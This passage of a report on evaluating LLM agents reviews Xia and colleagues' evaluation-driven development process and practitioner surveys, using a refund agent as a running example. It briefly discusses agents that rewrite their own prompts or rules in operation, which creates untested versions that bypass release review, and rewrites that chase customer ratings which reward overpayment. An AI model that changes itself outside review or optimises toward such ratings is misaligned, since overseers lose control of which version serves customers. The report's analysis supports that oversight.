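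The alerting rule should therefore depend on the failure. A payment larger than the order total should trigger an alert the first time, because a code check can confirm it with near certainty and the money may be hard to recover. A small fall in a judge's score for clarity can wait for the weekly review. The system should also group alerts that share a cause. When the old policy comes back into the index, refusals, repeat messages and transfers to staff may all rise on the same morning. Three separate alerts may send three people to look for the same page, so a single alert should show all three changes, with a few of the traces to help a developer start investigating.

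## A development process that joins the evaluations

The shop could repair its search index because someone had sampled live runs, kept a test suite to check the repair and had permission to change the index. A development process arranges these things in advance so that every evaluation result can be acted on. *An Evaluation-Driven Approach to Designing LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a process for LLM agents.

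Xia and colleagues posted that version on November 21, 2024, and a revision on March 27, 2025, under the title *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. The revision added counts from a review of 161 sources, a trial on a tax assistant and an explicit ranking of test scenarios by risk. A later version added "Operations" to the title, meaning the work of running an agent after release.

### Four steps

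In the March 2025 version, planning starts from what users want, which laws and rules apply, and how the agent is built. The team turns these into scenarios and ranks them by how severe the possible harm is, how sensitive the field is and how much risk the people affected will accept. Xia and colleagues recommend setting limits by reasoning both forward from a component to the harm it could cause and backward from a tolerable harm to a limit for the component. The shop reasoned backward when it derived its limit on skipped eligibility checks from a maximum of one wrong refund a day.

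The second step is to build test cases. The team picks public benchmarks for a baseline, collects documents from the field, asks experts for difficult cases and has a language model write rare ones. It also takes cases from the logs of earlier evaluations. For a tax assistant, an expert might contribute two conflicting readings of the rules on home-office deductions, and a model might invent a business in the middle of a merger. At the shop, the returns staff could contribute the case of the parcel that held three orders.

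The team then evaluates the agent offline on these cases and online after release, scoring both final results and intermediate artifacts. Automated evaluators pass ambiguous or risky results to a person. In one of the paper's examples, a medical assistant's diagnoses repeatedly conflict with medical guidelines when people write in languages that are rare in the model's training data. Monitoring detects the pattern and sends it to a human expert.

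In the last step, the team analyzes the results and improves the agent. It also updates the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. For example, the shop's team might argue that no customer can receive more than the order total because a gate compares every payment with the order. If a developer later adds a second payment tool that bypasses the gate, the argument no longer holds. Every existing test still passes, so the team could miss the problem if it had only test results and no written argument.

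### Test-driven and behavior-driven development

The process borrows from two older ways of writing software. In *test-driven development*, a programmer writes a test that fails and then writes just enough code to make it pass. In *behavior-driven development*, programmers and the people who ordered the software first agree on examples in plain language, such as "given a parcel that arrived 38 days ago, when the customer reports damage, then the shop refunds the original payment method".

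Xia and colleagues object that both methods focus on the period before release and base their tests on detailed requirements. But an agent has a broad goal and receives requests that no one specified in advance.

| | Test-driven | Behavior-driven | Evaluation-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work starts | A failing test for a small piece of code | An agreed example of what the software should do | Users' goals, rules and ranked risks |
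| Evidence of success | The test passes | The example works | Scores and pass rates, from chosen cases and live use |
| After release | Outside the method | Outside the method | Evaluation continues, and its results change the agent and the cases |

The last row understates what the older methods cover in practice, because ordinary software teams also monitor live services and write new tests after an incident. The difference in the second row is more important. Unlike a sorting function, which gives the same test result each time, an agent may pass the kettle case once and fail it an hour later.

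*Continuous integration*, which runs a fixed set of tests whenever a developer changes the code, needs a similar revision. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) proposes replacing it for agents with "continuous evaluation", based on a carefully maintained set of reference cases.

The shop can use all of these methods together. The payment gate and the eligibility tool are ordinary code, so test-driven development suits them. The day-38 example is a good way for the shop's managers to state what they want. The shop needs pass rates over repeated runs only for the agent's own choices.

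### Three layers

Xia and colleagues also propose a reference architecture, a general design that a team can adapt. It has three layers.

- The *supply chain layer* covers the work before release, such as planning, preparing data, choosing a model and testing the whole system. It includes a store for test cases, safety cases and offline results.
- The *agent layer* is the agent itself, with its planning, memory and guardrails, along with the users, tools and knowledge bases it deals with.
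- The *operation layer* holds the evaluators and the monitoring software that records traces and raises alerts.

If the withdrawn 30-day policy returned to the shop's search index, monitoring in the operation layer would flag it in the search results. In response, a guardrail in the agent layer could stop replies that quote the page. In the supply chain layer, developers would remove the page, add a case to the suite and test the agent again.

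The design is a useful checklist of parts. A team with no store for offline results, for example, will notice the gap. But teams must still decide which changes software may make without a person's approval. The evidence for the architecture is also thin. Xia and colleagues compared it with two earlier designs, both co-written by Lu and Zhu, who also co-wrote this paper, and argued that it meets a standard list of software qualities such as reliability and security. Neither exercise measured whether agents built this way fail less often.

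### Automatic adjustment and redevelopment

Software can use evaluation results to adjust an agent during operation, or people can use them to redevelop it. The paper's examples of automatic adjustment include trying another tool after repeated failures, using stored data when a service is down, and correcting the agent's memory when a user says "I meant 'quarterly' instead of 'monthly'". Redevelopment covers slower changes, such as stricter guardrails, a better retrieval system or a different model.

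Automatic adjustment helps the customer who is waiting now, which redevelopment can't do. However, Xia and colleagues warn that too many adjustments can make an agent unstable over time, though they don't specify how many.

An adjustment that lasts beyond the run, such as a rewritten prompt, a changed threshold or a new general rule in the agent's memory, also affects the next customer. In effect, it creates a new version of the agent that has not gone through the release gate. A retry after a timeout, by contrast, ends with the run, and developers can test the retry code before release.

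Suppose the refund agent fails in a steady 4% of runs. Each night, software scores 100 random runs without error and rewrites part of the prompt if it finds seven or more failures. Chance alone will produce that many failures on about 11% of nights, or roughly three times a month. If the rewrite has no effect, the next night will still show fewer than seven failures 89% of the time, so the software will keep most useless rewrites because they appear to have worked. Within a month, customers are using an agent with about three untested changes, and the 184 passes out of 200 that justified its release came from an earlier version.

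Rewrites that do have an effect may be worse if they follow customers' ratings, which reward overpayment.

The shop could let software choose only among settings that have already passed the suite. This works for a small number of settings. Five on/off settings have 32 combinations, and running each one five times on 200 cases takes 32,000 runs, compared with 1,000 for a single version. The trace should record which settings were active so a developer can reproduce a failure. The shop should switch off lasting adjustments during an A/B test, because otherwise neither group of customers uses a single version throughout the test.

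A division of work for the refund agent might look like this.

| Finding | What software does at once | What people do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The eligibility tool times out | Tries once more, then passes the claim to staff | Find out why the tool is slow |
| The search returns a withdrawn policy | Discards the passage and searches again | Remove the page from the index |
| A payment exceeds the order total | Blocks the payment | Trace the wrong amount to its source |
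| Customers give correct refusals low ratings | Nothing | Read a sample and perhaps improve the explanation |

All three automatic responses follow fixed rules, and none of them changes the agent for the next customer.

### What the literature review counted

Xia and colleagues based their process on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 sources from practitioners, such as technical reports and company posts. They searched on June 5, 2024, for work published since 2022, and added some important later sources through discussion.

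| | Academic sources (134) | Practitioner sources (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated only before deployment | 125 (93%) | 12 (44%) |
| Evaluated after deployment | 3 (2%) | 4 (15%) |
| Evaluated continuously | 6 (4%) | 11 (41%) |
| Went beyond fixed test cases | 3 (2%) | 5 (19%) |
| Used results to improve the system | 39 (29%) | 22 (81%) |
| Used only automated evaluators | 118 (88%) | 12 (44%) |

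The academic column makes academic work look worse than it is. Most academics have no deployed agent to monitor, and publishing a benchmark doesn't require fixing the systems it measures. The search terms also matched papers on language models in general, which probably brought in many studies of models without tools or users. The practitioner column has the opposite bias, because companies tend to write about evaluation when they have a success to report or a product to sell. It also has only 27 sources, so each one shifts a percentage by almost four points.

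A more serious problem is that the review reports the same counts for two different classifications of its 134 academic sources. In the first, 89 sources relied mainly on aggregate measures such as overall accuracy, 29 assessed intermediate artifacts, and 16 did both. In the second, 89 evaluated the model alone, 29 evaluated the whole system, and 16 evaluated both.

These are different questions. τ-bench, for example, tests a whole agent but scores only the final result, so it would count as "system" in one classification and "aggregate" in the other. The two sets of counts could match by coincidence, but the practitioner figures make an error more likely. They are 4, 8 and 15 in both places, and the passage about aggregate and intermediate measures labels them "model-level" and "system-level". Xia and colleagues may have used one classification for both questions or copied one set of numbers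 by mistake. The March 2025 version does not explain the match where it gives the counts.

Until someone settles this, "29 of 134" is poor evidence of how often researchers scored intermediate artifacts. The counts of when sources evaluated agents, and whether they used the results, don't have this problem. But they describe the literature of mid-2024, and agents have changed a great deal since then.

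### The tax-assistant trial

Xia and colleagues tried the process on an assistant for Australian tax professionals. The assistant retrieves passages from the tax office's documents and uses them to analyze a client's situation. In their plan, the researchers ranked goals such as accurate retrieval, good advice, speed and privacy by potential impact. The risks included that a user might paste in a client's personal financial data and that invented advice might lead to legal trouble.

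The team began with a ready-made evaluation package, then built tax-specific cases with tax professionals and representatives of the tax office. Many advisory questions have several valid answers, depending on how much risk a client will accept, so the team emphasized relevance to the question and its context. It had enough real tax data, so it didn't need a model to invent cases. The evaluation exposed repeated searches and irrelevant citations, so the team changed the workflow to reduce them. It also adjusted the guardrails to keep out sensitive or outdated tax information.

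The trial shows that a team can follow the steps on a real project and find faults worth fixing. It does not test the half of the process that concerns live use, because the researchers worked mainly on the stage before deployment and ran their pilot offline, in simulated environments. They describe automatic adjustments to retrieval and planning, but not under live conditions, where such adjustments could make an agent unstable. They also give no before-and-after scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

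The second piece of evidence is a comparison with three practitioners' posts, whose advice agrees with the four steps. But the paper also cites two of these posts as sources for parts of the process, so some agreement was certain.

A controlled comparison of teams with and without the process would be expensive. The shop could test the planning step much more cheaply by counting, after the agent's first month in live use, how many of the serious failures came from a risk listed in the plan. If only two out of ten did, the planning missed the causes of most of the serious failures.

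### How teams evaluate in practice

Surveys of working teams show a different pattern from the academic literature. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on data collected between April and November 2025, from interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described deployed systems.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs, which is roughly what this report calls a test suite. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Of the other five, one had experts label cases from scratch, and four assembled cases from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Many of these teams did most of their measuring after deployment, whereas academic researchers in mid-2024 mostly evaluated only before deployment.

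This doesn't mean that suites are unnecessary, because every team interviewed had already got an agent into use, and the sample can't show how many others failed for lack of testing. Many deployed agents also worked under close supervision. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. One team's agent recommends fixes for software incidents, and engineers carry them out. Like the small shop whose employee reads every draft refund, such a team will need a suite more if it takes the person out of the process.

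Some teams lacked test suites because test cases were hard to build. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams needed months to collect and label their own. Teams can also find out late whether an answer was correct. The team behind an agent for insurance claims learns of some errors only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

Thirty-one respondents with deployed agents said how they check correctness, and could name more than one method. Human review was the most common, at 74%, followed by LLM judges at 52% and rule-based checks at 42%. The abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation is too strong, because the question asked which methods teams used, not which they relied on most. With 31 answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the 74% figure runs from 57% to 86%.

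Most teams that used a judge also used human review, and in the interviews every team with a judge did. Two of the interviewed teams sent experts all low-confidence outputs and a random sample of high-confidence ones. The random sample is essential because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

Agents that rewrite themselves appeared to be rare. Of 53 deployed systems, 79% used prompts written by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and 9% used automatic prompt optimizers. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams kept their agents to predefined workflows. These teams usually chose control over adaptability, though tools for automatic optimization have spread since 2025.

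*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The participants worked on chatbots, summarizers and other LLM products, only some of which would count as agents. Some results were too vague to act on. When a tester called one chatbot patronizing, the team believed her but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length or the flow of the conversation. Other results were precise, but teams couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval system or the model had caused them.

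One participant's team measured *groundedness*, meaning whether the retrieved documents support an answer. The team chose it partly because colleagues objected to it least. When she asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?", the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. No one would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

These interviews can be accurate even though 22 of the 27 practitioner sources in the literature review used results to improve their systems. A team may improve its prompts after some evaluations and still be stuck after most of them, and the teams that publish their methods are probably the ones that manage best. The interviews are probably closer to ordinary practice, although 19 people recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences can't show how common the problem is. An earlier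 study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues summarize, had 332 survey responses and also found weaknesses in evaluation. Only 36.3% of respondents reported proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% said they chose metrics ad hoc.

The planning step could close part of this gap if the team decides what each score is for before collecting any. One interviewed practitioner already does this. He lists the outcomes that must not happen, derives requirements from them and ties every test to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product has broken. For the refund agent, one unwanted outcome is paying a customer twice. The requirement is at most one completed refund per item, and the test sends the same request again after a timeout. Before the first run, the shop also writes down that a single failure blocks the release and that the developer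 of the payment tool has to fix it.

The shop should drop a score if no value of it would lead to a decision. It could start by spending an afternoon listing the five worst outcomes it can think of and writing a page of notes, then add the rest of the process as the agent gets more customers and less supervision.
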